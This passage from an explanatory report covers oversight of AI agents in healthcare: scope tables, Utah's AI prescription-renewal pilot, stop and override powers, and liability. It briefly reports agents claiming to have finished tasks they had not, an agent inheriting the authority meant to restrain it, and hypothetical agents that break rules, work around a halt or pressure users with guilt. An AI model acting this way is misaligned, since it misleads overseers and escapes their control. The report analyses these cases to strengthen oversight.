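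Limits enforced outside the model still apply when the model doesn't follow its instructions. Access rights are the most basic of these limits. SMART on FHIR, an authorisation framework for electronic health records, lets a hospital restrict an agent to certain types of record, for certain patients, during certain sessions. The record system rejects all other requests. For the invented home-care agent, the ordering software could also reject any quantity above the prescribed dose, the pharmacy account could have a monthly spending cap, and permission to renew a medicine could expire after six months unless a nurse extends it.

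Staff can quickly test whether a product enforces a limit or only instructs the agent to follow it. In a test account with no link to a real pharmacy, they can tell the agent to break the limit. A refusal proves little, because the model may just have followed its instructions that time. Staff should then send the forbidden order directly, using the agent's login. If the order goes through, the limit was only an instruction.

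Even enforced limits can be badly chosen. A dose ceiling stops ten tablets but not one tablet of the wrong medicine. It would not have stopped the repeat order for ibuprofen in the kidney case, which was for the prescribed quantity. Ten small orders can each stay under a cap but together exceed it, so the cap should also apply to the monthly total. An expiry date is dangerous if it stops reminders for a heart medicine on day 30. The nurse needs a warning beforehand, and somebody has to decide what continues in the meantime.

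Many sensible rules, such as "Tell the nurse if someone sounds confused", can't be turned into software checks because they depend on the model's judgment. The service can still use such instructions, but it shouldn't rely on one alone to protect against serious harm.

### A scope table for the home-care agent

Suppose the managers of the invented service write a cautious first draft of the limits, under which a nurse must approve 1% of the agent's 12,000 daily actions. At five minutes each, those 120 approvals would take 10 hours a day, which is more than one full-time shift, every day of the week.

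The draft required approval for all 50 prescription orders, 10 changes to medicine lists, 10 cancelled visits or postponed tests, and 50 ordinary visits that the agent wanted to move. The managers then look for actions that staff could reverse in time, and reach this version:

| Action | Per day | If it is wrong | Permission | Limits the software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine reminder | 1,200 | Wrong dose within minutes | Free | Only from a list a nurse has confirmed. She must confirm it again every 30 days and after illness or a hospital stay |
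| Other reminders, routine messages, record entries | 10,590 | Usually minor | Free | Fixed recipients, and no right to edit the medicine list |
| Change to the medicine list | 10 | Repeated wrong doses | Approval first | The agent can only draft the change |
| Prescription order that differs from the last | 10 | Wrong medicine or dose | Approval first | No order leaves without the nurse's release |
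| Repeat of a short course | 6 | Treatment continues after it should have ended | Approval first | The same release |
| Unchanged repeat of a long-term medicine | 34 | Wrong supply, which staff can cancel until the pharmacy hands it over | Notice to the nurse | Ceiling on quantity, earliest reorder date, spending cap, expiry after six months |
| Booking or moving an ordinary visit | 140 | Inconvenience, or a few hours without help | Notice to the coordinator | No move of more than one day |
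| Cancelling a visit or postponing a test | 10 | Loss of care or of a safety check | Approval first | Tests carry a separate label in the calendar |
| Calling a nurse or the emergency services | Under 1 | A false alarm costs time, a missed one may cost a life | Free, with immediate notice | No cap on the number of calls |
| Changing a dose on its own, ordering controlled drugs, editing its own limits or logs | 0 | Serious, and possibly hidden | Prohibited | No access |

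Approvals fall from 120 to 36 a day, and reviewing them takes three hours. That is more than the half hour in the earlier, coarser plan because the finer list also includes cancelled care, short courses and changes to medicine lists. If the service can't spare three hours, it should give the agent fewer tasks or fewer people to look after. Cutting each review to one minute would in theory save as much time, but it would defeat most of the purpose of the review.

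The permissions table in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* is stricter on one row, requiring explicit approval for every clinical order, including the 34 unchanged repeats. A service whose agent has no track record would do well to start with this rule and move the repeats to notice later.

### Rules, values and escalation conditions

This scope table would have sent both dangerous steps in the kidney case to a nurse, but only because its writers already knew the case. The next harm caused by a series of actions will probably arise from different steps. Baum and colleagues designed their written agenda for this problem.

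The agent's normative agenda has four kinds of content. Purposes define what the agent should achieve and which aim comes first when two conflict. Authorisation boundaries define what it may and may not do, which a scope table covers. Considerations are the values and professional commitments that should guide it where the rules don't settle a case. Escalation triggers are the conditions under which it must hand over to a person, such as uncertainty, a new situation, high stakes, or a series of actions that is drifting off course.

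The invented service's purpose might be to help people take their medicines at home, putting safety ahead of convenience. One consideration might be that a blood test needed to use a medicine safely is part of the treatment. One trigger might be a third change to the same person's plan within two weeks.

Baum and colleagues think considerations are essential in addition to the scope table because of how people normally delegate. A manager can leave much unsaid with a new nurse, who has absorbed the values of her profession, and can ask her whether she sees why the blood test matters. An agent has no such professional training, and explaining something to it in conversation may not change how it acts next week, so the reasons have to be in writing.

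Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, because students ask at short notice. No single refusal is wrong, but the leader would reject the pattern as soon as she saw it. Without a written commitment to her students, neither the agent nor an inspector has anything to compare the pattern with.

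The agenda also needs rules that further facts can override. "Move an appointment when the person asks" is a good rule unless a prescription depends on the appointment. Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all such exceptions beforehand, so they ask for an agenda that people can revise rather than a complete one.

The scheme runs as a cycle. In the specification phase, the responsible person writes the agenda and can try it out in a simulation. During runtime, the agent acts and hands over when a trigger applies. In the inspection phase, the person reads whole courses of action, not just single steps. This can reveal expectations she held but never wrote down, cases where the agent had to choose between two rules, and decisions that patients or families object to. She then changes the agenda for the next cycle.

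The cycle can repeat at different intervals. A home-care service might inspect escalated cases every day, a sample of complete patient histories every month, and the whole agenda when it takes on a new group of patients. To support this, the software must let people state a rule with its reasons and exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and apply a revised rule before the next inspection. A log of a million machine-readable justifications would be impractical for a person to read, even if each one were accurate.

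### Four ways the scheme can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures and ask who must answer for each. The same blood test can illustrate all of them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example in the invented home-care service | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The managers let the agent move any appointment on request and forget about tests | The person who set the agenda |
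| **Translation** | The system doesn't turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The managers forbid moving safety tests, but the software has only one type of appointment | The provider |
| **Compliance** | The agent has the rule and doesn't keep to it | The agent moves the test anyway, because the woman asks three times and sounds upset | The provider |
| **Inspection** | Nobody compares what the agent did with the agenda | The log shows six postponed tests in a month, and a manager signs it unread | The person who skipped the inspection, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

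These failures need different repairs, because rewriting a rule won't fix a compliance failure and improving the model won't supply a missing rule. One event often involves several failures. Baum and colleagues also concede that some translation and compliance failures will look like ordinary malfunctions with no clear fault.

An inspector who reads only what the agent reports can also miss compliance failures. Baum and colleagues cite a test by Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported completing a task when they hadn't. An inspector in the home-care service should therefore compare the agent's log with the pharmacy's and the clinic's own records.

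Harm can occur without any of the four failures. Baum and colleagues hold that the person who set the agenda doesn't automatically deserve blame in that case, but still owes those affected an explanation because she had the chance to take precautions.

### Does the scheme only create an illusion of control?

Baum and colleagues take seriously the objection that a service could write an agenda, hold monthly inspections and file every revision without changing what the agent does. The paperwork would look like control and might even satisfy an auditor. They point in reply to three features of their scheme. The agenda gives reasons and exceptions, which makes it visibly different from a list of boxes to tick. The inspections examine whole courses of action rather than just collecting records. The person in charge also remains answerable for harm whether or not she completed the paperwork.

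They claim only that these features make the illusion possible to recognise, not that they prevent it. This reply is honest but weak for the patient, since an explanation after the harm can't protect anyone from it. Recognising the illusion also depends on someone outside the routine looking closely enough to tell a real inspection from one done for show.

The scheme by Baum and colleagues does suggest a harder test, because it requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes. A service can check this by altering one rule in a test copy, rerunning the same cases and comparing the results. If the agent behaves exactly as before in cases the rule should affect, the agenda isn't controlling it. Counting the revisions that inspections have produced is also useful. Managers should be suspicious if a year of inspections leads to no changes in the agenda, though this is possible.

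### Widening the limits: Utah's prescription pilot

Inspection can also justify giving an agent more freedom, which is the principle behind the AMA's framework. Deciding how much evidence is enough is hard, but Utah has given an unusually concrete answer in a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions.

Utah and the company signed an agreement in January 2026. Patients confirm that they are in Utah, and the system reviews their prescriptions and asks them clinical questions. It then sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables. The system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one.

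Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI may renew medicines in that class on its own. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, sampling and after-the-fact audits continue.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has useful terms for anyone writing a permitted scope. It grants permission for 12 months and only for the services in the company's proposal. Changes to the proposal need written approval. Every month the company must report how many renewals its AI accepted and denied, and how often reviewing physicians agreed. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

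About three months after launch, the office's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that it was still in the first of three phases, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. Some early headlines had suggested that the AI was already renewing prescriptions without physicians. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that deliberate abuse could exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also said that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

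TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would have issued about 65 renewals that a physician would have held back, and it escalated about 87 cases unnecessarily.

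Before the pilot, Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The gap between that figure and 91% shows why services should test an agent on their own work before relying on a supplier's figure. It doesn't prove that the company exaggerated, because the two figures come from different tasks and measures.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that the state hadn't consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the department declined to end the pilot. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)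 reported that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled no plan to intervene.

By October 2026 Utah was extending the experiment. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) reports pilots with three more companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and that two health systems (Intermountain and University of Utah Health) have signed on. The autonomy of Doctronic's AI still depends on its progress through the three phases, not on the number of pilots.

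### What 250 reviewed cases prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one class and find no errors, though at the pilot's actual rate they would have questioned about 22. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance that all 250 renewals are correct is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 250 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 29% |
| 1.2% | 5% |
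| 2% | 0.6% |

At 95% confidence, a clean record over about 250 cases rules out only error rates above about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the same limit. An agent that makes 12 errors in every 1,000 renewals would still pass about one time in 20. If 20 classes of medicine all had that error rate, at least one would probably pass by luck. To lower the limit to 0.1%, physicians would have to review about 3,000 cases without finding an error.

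Whether 1.2% is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors could cause. It may be tolerable if the worst outcome is an unnecessary month of a harmless medicine, but not for a blood thinner. A review rule therefore needs both a minimum number of cases and a pass mark, and riskier drugs should require more cases and a higher pass mark. Error rates can also differ between medicines in the same class, so if 240 of the 250 cases involve one common drug, physicians have learned little about the others.

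The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise errors. In Utah, they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss anything it failed to ask about. Access to the patient's health record would help. In a *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require that access.

The medical board warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Reviewing renewals one at a time cannot solve this problem, because each renewal could be correct on the day, and 250 physicians could agree with 250 of them, while the treatment as a whole gets steadily worse. The remedy is to limit consecutive renewals, after which the patient has to see a clinician.

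Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer advocacy group, objects that reviewing only an initial batch makes human oversight episodic instead of continuous. This is a fair criticism of any rule that ends review after case 250, but a less convincing argument for reviewing every renewal forever, given how often reviewers accept wrong advice. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, worries more that a vendor will change a system after it has won acceptance and nobody will examine it as closely as before.

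The invented home-care service could adapt Utah's rule. Its agent places 34 unchanged repeats of long-term medicines a day, so a nurse would review 250 in about eight days, too soon to detect harm that takes weeks to appear. A better rule would keep these orders under approval until the nurse has reviewed 3,000 of them, which would take about three months, and staff have checked what happened to the patients. The managers would write down beforehand how many errors they will accept. If the agent passes, its orders would move to notice, not straight to free action.

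After that, the nurse could review five randomly chosen orders a day. If a software update raised the error rate to 2%, she would need about a month of samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Reviewing every order after an update would give her the same chance in less than five days. Orders should therefore need her approval again for a time after any change to the underlying model, and immediately after a single serious error.

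## Deciding who may stop, overrule or extend the agent

Limits on an agent hold only if someone can enforce them and change them. Organisations often call this authority "override", but the word covers four different powers:

- stopping the agent, for one person or for everyone
- reversing a single decision
- changing the permitted scope, by narrowing or widening it
- withdrawing the agent from use.

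Someone who should have one of these powers may be a poor choice for another. A nurse can see that an order is wrong, but she can't judge from that one order whether the agent should renew blood thinners for 200 people.

Each power also needs its own controls in the software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes products that let users hand over authority but give them almost no way to limit it. In two of its incidents, an agent exceeded its remit and the product was cut back for everyone, because there was no option between full operation and none. An action can be reversed only if the software keeps what is needed to undo it. The right to cancel an order can't be used if the link to the pharmacy has no cancel message, so a service has to decide on these powers before it buys the product.

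### Who should hold each power

The law offers little guidance on who may stop, overrule or extend an agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. The EU AI Act requires deployers to suspend a risky system but doesn't specify who in the organisation may order the suspension.

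A hospital or community service could divide the powers like this:

| | Stop | Reverse one decision | Change the permitted scope | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | Anything the agent does for them | Refuse it, or ask a person to review it | Narrow it for themselves | For themselves, if other care is available |
| **Nurse on duty** | Any function that is safe to halt, for one person or everyone | Orders, bookings and messages | Narrow it for one person until the next review | May request it |
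| **Physician** | Same as the nurse | Anything that affects treatment | Narrow it for their patients, and veto a widening that affects treatment | May request it |
| **Service manager** | The whole agent, once replacement care is ready | Bookings and other non-clinical decisions | Narrow it for everyone | Temporarily |
| **Governance committee** | No role in an emergency | Hears complaints | Alone may widen it | Permanently |
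| **Manufacturer** | A faulty function, with immediate warning to the service | None | May only propose changes | May end supply after notice |

Patients bear the harm and often know things the records don't show, for example that they have already taken the tablet. At home, a patient may also be the only person present. "Assistive care when the person receiving it is in command" covers disputes between patients and their carers.

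Nurses are usually the first staff to notice trouble, and physicians answer for treatment. The manager can call in extra staff when the agent is off, so she is the right person to shut it down entirely. But her budget may depend on the agent doing more, so she shouldn't widen its scope alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), written about the companies that build the most advanced AI, lists independence among the things a person needs to stop a system, along with information, authority and time. A committee can supply some independence if it includes a clinician and a patient representative who gain nothing from the agent's output, but it meets too rarely to handle emergencies.

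The manufacturer may be the first to discover a fault that affects many customers, but it doesn't know who is relying on the agent's reminders that night. It should therefore warn the care service before switching anything off, unless waiting would do more harm than an unannounced shutdown.

The agent must not be able to inherit anyone's power to stop, overrule or extend it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* mentions a rule at Amazon Web Services requiring two people to sign off, which failed to restrain an agent because the agent had inherited the authority meant to enforce it. A home-care agent that runs under a manager's login could widen its own scope in the same way.

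### Many people may stop it, few may widen it

Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, propose separating the right to restrict a system of agents from the right to restore it. Restrictions that the organisation has authorised in advance would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, while restarting would require new evidence and independent approval. They argue that a narrow emergency stop can be justified on weaker evidence than a restart requires. They offer the scheme as a default for debate and have not tested it.

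The amount of evidence needed to stop an agent depends on how much harm a mistaken stop can do. Suppose a stop does harm *C* whether or not the agent is faulty, and leaving a faulty agent running does harm *H*. If the chance of a fault is *p*, stopping is better when *p* × *H* exceeds *C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C*/*H*.

How sure a nurse should be of a fault before halting the agent depends on how much harm the fault would do compared with the halt. Delaying a repeat order overnight is a nuisance if the person has tablets left. If a wrong order would do 50 times as much harm as the delay, she should halt it even if she thinks the chance of a fault is only 3%. Halting all medicine reminders at eight in the morning, however, could injure people. If the suspected fault would do only twice as much harm as that halt, she should be more than 50% sure of the fault before stopping the reminders.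 These ratios are invented, but a service can agree on rough ones with a clinician.

Perez describes the same range in older machines. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. In the invented home-care service, halting orders is like stopping the escalator, so everyone on duty should be able to do it. Halting reminders for all 200 people is more like shutting down the plant, so only people who can arrange replacement reminders should be able to do that.

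Even when everyone is allowed to stop an agent, nobody may do it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A care service should name one person per shift who is expected to stop the agent when necessary, while still allowing others to do so.

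Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, no stop occurred. Among incidents where a stop had been possible, usually no one had the legal authority to stop the system when the harm was informational, economic or societal, while the technical means were usually missing when the harm was physical or the system was agentic. The data come from a database of harmful incidents, so they probably miss stops that came early enough to prevent harm. Because a care agent can do harm through both messages and orders, its overseers need both the legal authority and the technical means to stop it.

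Under the strict rule on restarting, a nurse may hesitate to call a halt on Saturday if she knows it will last until Monday's committee meeting. The service could let her undo an obvious slip herself, such as halting orders for the wrong person. After any other halt, a manager and a clinician who were not involved could decide within a few hours whether to restart within the old limits, since that doesn't need the full committee.

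What an agent can do sometimes expands without anyone requesting it. Han and Boyle imagine a delivery system whose supervisor closes a region by withholding new routes. The agents learn to reuse old routes, so vehicles keep entering the closed region, although every agent stays within its permissions. In the home-care case, an update might let the agent answer the pharmacy's questions by message. If the nurse then halted the ordering function, the agent could still confirm the same order in a message.

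An update that weakens a mechanism for stopping the agent should need the same approval as one that widens the agent's scope. Han and Boyle suggest recording, for each restriction, what it blocks, the evidence that it works, the service that must continue, and the changes that trigger a new check. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) includes a similar rule in its specification for a hospital discharge agent, where a model upgrade requires new tests of the agent's limits and escalations, as well as clinical sign-off.

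### Four conditions for a real overseer

A person can hold a power on paper and still be unable to use it. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue in a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine* that involving a clinician does not by itself create meaningful oversight. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they identify four conditions under which human judgment can protect patients:

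- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
- practical ability to intervene.

They argue that relying on a human in the loop leaves safety to individual vigilance. They want organisations to build oversight into the clinical, organisational and technical environment, from procurement through monitoring to the system's retirement. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, restates the second condition as "cognitive space", which suggests more than time. A nurse may have five minutes free and still be unable to think about a dose because another patient has just collapsed.

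*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a separate article in *The Lancet*, is more sceptical, calling human-in-the-loop oversight symbolic reassurance more than substantive protection. The four conditions address one of its reasons, that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly. Its other reasons are that AI can amplify existing inequities at scale, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harms that arise from overlapping disadvantages. The four conditions don't solve these problems for a nurse who sees one case at a time. She can't tell that the agent postpones tests more often for older migrants, but a committee with data on all 200 people can.

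Neither article measures whether better conditions prevent harm. The four conditions are probably necessary, but the Pakistani trial gives reason to doubt that they are sufficient. Trained physicians in that trial did worse when they received wrong advice, even though they had time and were free to reject it.

### Checking the conditions on a night shift

Suppose the invented home-care service names a nurse as overseer from 10 pm to 7 am. She also answers calls from people at home. A manager could check each condition as follows:

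| Condition | Check | Reason to fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Show her three recent cases, one with a planted error. Ask what the agent may do next and what continues after a halt | She misses the error, or believes that halting orders also halts reminders |
| **Time** | Compare the times of alerts and her other calls over 14 nights, and find the longest wait | An urgent alert waited longer than the patient safely could |
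| **Authority** | Read the written rule. Ask her and her manager separately whether she may halt all orders without phoning anyone | Their answers differ, or the last nurse who did it got into trouble |
| **Practical ability** | At 3 am, ask her to halt orders for a test patient, using the device and login she has with her | Her login has expired, or only the day office has the control |

The nurse can have enough time overall and still be unavailable when an urgent alert arrives. Six alerts that take ten minutes each fill only one of her nine hours. But if she is on a 40-minute call with someone who has fallen, an alert that arrives one minute into the call waits 39 minutes. The service therefore needs a second person for urgent alerts.

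The check applies to one person on one shift. A temporary nurse who takes over the next night may know nothing about the agent and have no login. Even if someone is named on the rota, the service should fix any condition that fails or keep the agent from doing the tasks that depend on that condition at night.

### Tasks move to the agent, responsibility stays with staff

Clinicians expect to answer for what agents do, whatever the conditions. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. Each video interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and began with a short explanation of agentic AI. The researchers then looked for patterns of meaning in the transcripts and developed five themes:

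1. AI moves from assisting decisions to organising work.
2. Automation redistributes work instead of removing it.
3. Staff delegate the action but not the responsibility.
4. Working conditions and health could improve or worsen.
5. Meaningful control depends on how the organisation sets it up.

Participants were fairly willing to delegate scheduling, documentation and coordination, but were more worried about tasks involving risk or professional judgment. They expected to save time on paperwork but to spend some of it checking the agent, work that Mache and colleagues call "second-order workload".

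When discussing responsibility, physicians spoke more about being accountable for bad outcomes, while nurses spoke more about having to notice and correct a wrong action. One nurse pointed out that patients would come to the staff about an error rather than discuss it with the AI. Another expected never to feel "done", because the agent would keep working after she had finished. A service can reduce that burden by recording at each handover who oversees the agent next and when the previous person's duty ends.

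These were mostly expectations, because the participants did not yet routinely work with such agents. Many had probably volunteered because the subject interested them, and the opening explanation may have shaped their answers. The study shows why a clinician might refuse to oversee an agent, but not how much checking real agents cause.

Mache and colleagues describe an accountability gap, in which a person answers for an agent's action despite having had little control over it. They conclude that staff cannot reasonably take full responsibility for actions they can't adequately observe, understand, interrupt or reconstruct. These four conditions can therefore also help determine who is to blame. If the night nurse couldn't halt an order because she had no working login, whoever put her on the rota without one is responsible for that failure.

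### Who answers for harm

Current debates about liability focus on three main parties. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, which uses diabetes as its example, explains that when a system only supports decisions, the physician might be responsible as the final decision-maker. The organisation may share liability if it deploys an unsafe or untested tool, trains staff poorly or provides too little oversight. The developer may be liable if the system is flawed.

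*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party can do. Developers would define the intended use, document limitations and validate updates. Healthcare organisations would handle procurement, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incidents. Clinicians would interpret the output for the individual patient. A clinician who can't inspect the training data or change an update shouldn't bear all the responsibility.

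Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects modern medical practice. *Beyond Automation* warns against assigning responsibility simply by having a person sign off at the end of an algorithmic process.

In the kidney case, the nurse approved three actions that each looked correct. Under the proposal for gastroenterology, the software company would be responsible if its product could not mark a blood test as a safety check. The service would be responsible for letting the agent move such tests and for showing the nurse one action at a time. The second doctor would be responsible for signing another ibuprofen order if the woman's record showed her other two medicines. The nurse would still be responsible for anything she could see but ignored. A court might decide differently, because these are proposals and liability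 law varies between countries.

In an economic analysis, *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) also finds no single best liability rule. The choice between negligence (a party pays for carelessness), strict liability (it pays regardless of fault) and a safe harbour (a party that met a set standard is protected) depends on what the record of a case can establish. Chan also notes that developers can design the record on which their future liability depends. A care service should therefore keep its own copies of orders, alerts and halts instead of relying only on the supplier's logs.

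*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews AI-mediated decisions, when, with what information, and with what power to reverse them. Patients should also be able to find out who is answerable and ask that person to reconsider. The service can also promise not to discipline anyone who stops the agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong. That promise can't protect a nurse from a lawsuit or a professional regulator, which is why the AMA is seeking legal protection for doctors who reject AI advice.

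### When people disagree or nobody answers

Suppose the night nurse halts the agent's blood pressure reminders for a man who feels faint, but his doctor, reached by phone, wants him to keep taking the medicine. The doctor may decide the treatment, but the agent can stay halted, and the nurse can phone the man herself when his next tablet is due. If two physicians disagree about the treatment, the service needs a named senior clinician to settle it. Until then, the agent should change nothing on its own, and a clinician should decide what care continues, since leaving a treatment unchanged can also do harm.

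An agent that acts across two organisations is harder to stop. Perez warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Han and Boyle consider authority hardest to settle where no administrator controls every copy or channel. Suppose a hospital's discharge agent sends medicine lists to a home-care agent, and both agents order from the same pharmacy. If the home-care nurse halts her agent's orders, the hospital's agent still orders the medicine.

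The two organisations could agree beforehand that each may block what enters its own system, that if one halts a patient's orders, an immediate message goes to the other, and that orders resume only when both consent. One named clinician should be responsible for the patient's whole medicine list. Ranisch and Salloch (2026) point out in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* that assigning blame afterwards is also harder when several agents contribute to a medical decision.

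The hospital discharge agent in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* stops if missing chart data remain unresolved for two hours, and it passes the case to the clinician on call if it exceeds a time limit. Limits like these prevent an agent from treating silence as consent when nobody answers.

Adding names to the call list helps less than it seems to, because everyone on it may be asleep or the phone network may be down. Three people who each miss one call in ten would all miss the same call only one time in a thousand if they missed calls independently, but these shared causes make that more likely. A service that can't reach anyone for several hours at night should not let its agent start tasks that could need a clinician during those hours.

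### A route to human review where clinicians are scarce

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) proposes that no autonomous diagnostic agent should produce a final, unreviewable clinical outcome, even in parts of sub-Saharan Africa where a clinician may be unavailable on most days. A patient or clinician must be able to ask a health professional to review the output before anyone acts on it. Brown and Yamoah want health institutions to verify that this review is possible before they buy a system, however accurate it is, because few countries in the region have enforceable AI rules.

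The proposal also requires telling patients in plain language that a computer system analysed their data and that they may request a human review. A third principle is that patients and clinicians each get an explanation they can use.

One of their cases is software in Tanzania that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. In an early validation study, the software ranked a random patient with tuberculosis above a random person without it 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Health programmes value such software because it works without a trained reader on site. Requiring a radiologist for every image would remove that benefit and leave some people without screening.

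The proposal partly avoids this objection because it requires a route to review but not a review of every output. In an invented example, a programme screens 1,000 people a day and 2% ask for a five-minute review, so a remote reader needs 100 minutes a day. Brown and Yamoah acknowledge that whether such routes are feasible in poorly resourced clinics still needs study, and they present their principles as hypotheses. They also infer much of the lack of protection for patients from omissions in published studies and policies, but these omissions can't show what staff tell patients in practice.

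A more serious weakness is that patients have to know when to ask for a second opinion. Someone whom the software wrongly clears of tuberculosis has little reason to ask and may infect others. A programme with one remote reader would do better to reserve some of her time for borderline scores, a random sample of negative results, and people who still have symptoms after a negative result. That would still miss some cases, but it would not depend on the patient suspecting an error.

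## Assistive care when the person receiving it is in command

Unlike in hospital care, the agent in assistive care works in someone's home, often with no professional present. Many of its actions concern daily life more than treatment, such as when the person receiving care gets up, what she eats and who hears about her day. A nurse has no special expertise in these matters, and the person is normally entitled to decide them, so she can be in command of the agent herself.

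In the invented home-care service, the managers have been in command so far, and they still need to be, because they answer for the safety of 200 people. The service could divide command by setting outer limits for everyone, such as a ban on ordering controlled drugs, and letting each person receiving care decide what happens within them. Each person could then stop the agent, reverse what it does, narrow its scope or give it up, the four powers that "Deciding who may stop, overrule or extend the agent" distinguishes.

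### Four claims on one agent

The person receiving care has the strongest claim to be in command because she lives with the results. Relatives often arrange the care, provide much of it unpaid and notice changes before professionals do. That is a good reason to listen to them, but in many countries a daughter has no general authority over her mother unless a court order or a power of attorney gives her some.

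Paid carers have to work alongside the agent. They can refuse an instruction that would injure someone, and they should know when the agent records them. The service owes the person safe care and may withdraw a function that it can't run safely. But it shouldn't threaten to stop helping her wash because she has switched off the agent's reports, since she would then have no real choice about the reports.

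These claims are harder to sort out when a relative buys the agent privately and no service has a duty to oversee it. The software may treat the buyer as the user because that person holds the account, which puts whoever has the password in command. Before buying an agent for her father, a daughter should check whether he can stop it and turn off its reports without asking her.

### What the UN disability convention requires

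The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, is the broadest legal basis for user command. The EU and all its member states are parties to it. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. This means that they hold rights and can make decisions that others must recognise. States must give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity. In supported decision-making, someone helps a person understand the options, remember them and communicate a choice, but that person makes the decision. In substituted decision-making, a guardian or official decides for them.

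Article 12 also requires safeguards to ensure that measures affecting someone's legal capacity respect that person's rights, will and preferences, are free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, last as short a time as possible and undergo regular independent review.

The UN committee that monitors the Convention concluded in 2014 that states must replace substituted decision-making altogether. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wants others to act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their view of her best interests. Some governments disagree. Australia and Canada, for example, declared that they understand the Convention to permit substituted decisions in some circumstances.

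The Convention binds states, so it affects a home-care company or a daughter mainly through national law and the terms of public contracts. Other articles bear on agents at home. Article 19 covers living independently and being included in the community, Article 22 protects privacy wherever someone lives, and Article 9 requires states to make information technology accessible.

An agent could help someone make decisions by explaining a choice in plain words, repeating the explanation the next day and reminding her what she decided last month. It could also steer her decisions. If she asks to switch off a function and the agent replies that her daughter will worry, it is pressuring her, perhaps to benefit a supplier that earns more when she keeps the function. The service should approve the wording of such replies beforehand and leave out appeals to guilt.

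### How much control people want

Researchers often study control through *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and to rate each on six questions about matters such as control, decision-making and responsibility. Their statistical model gives these ratings on a five-point scale:

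| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| It acts alone, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
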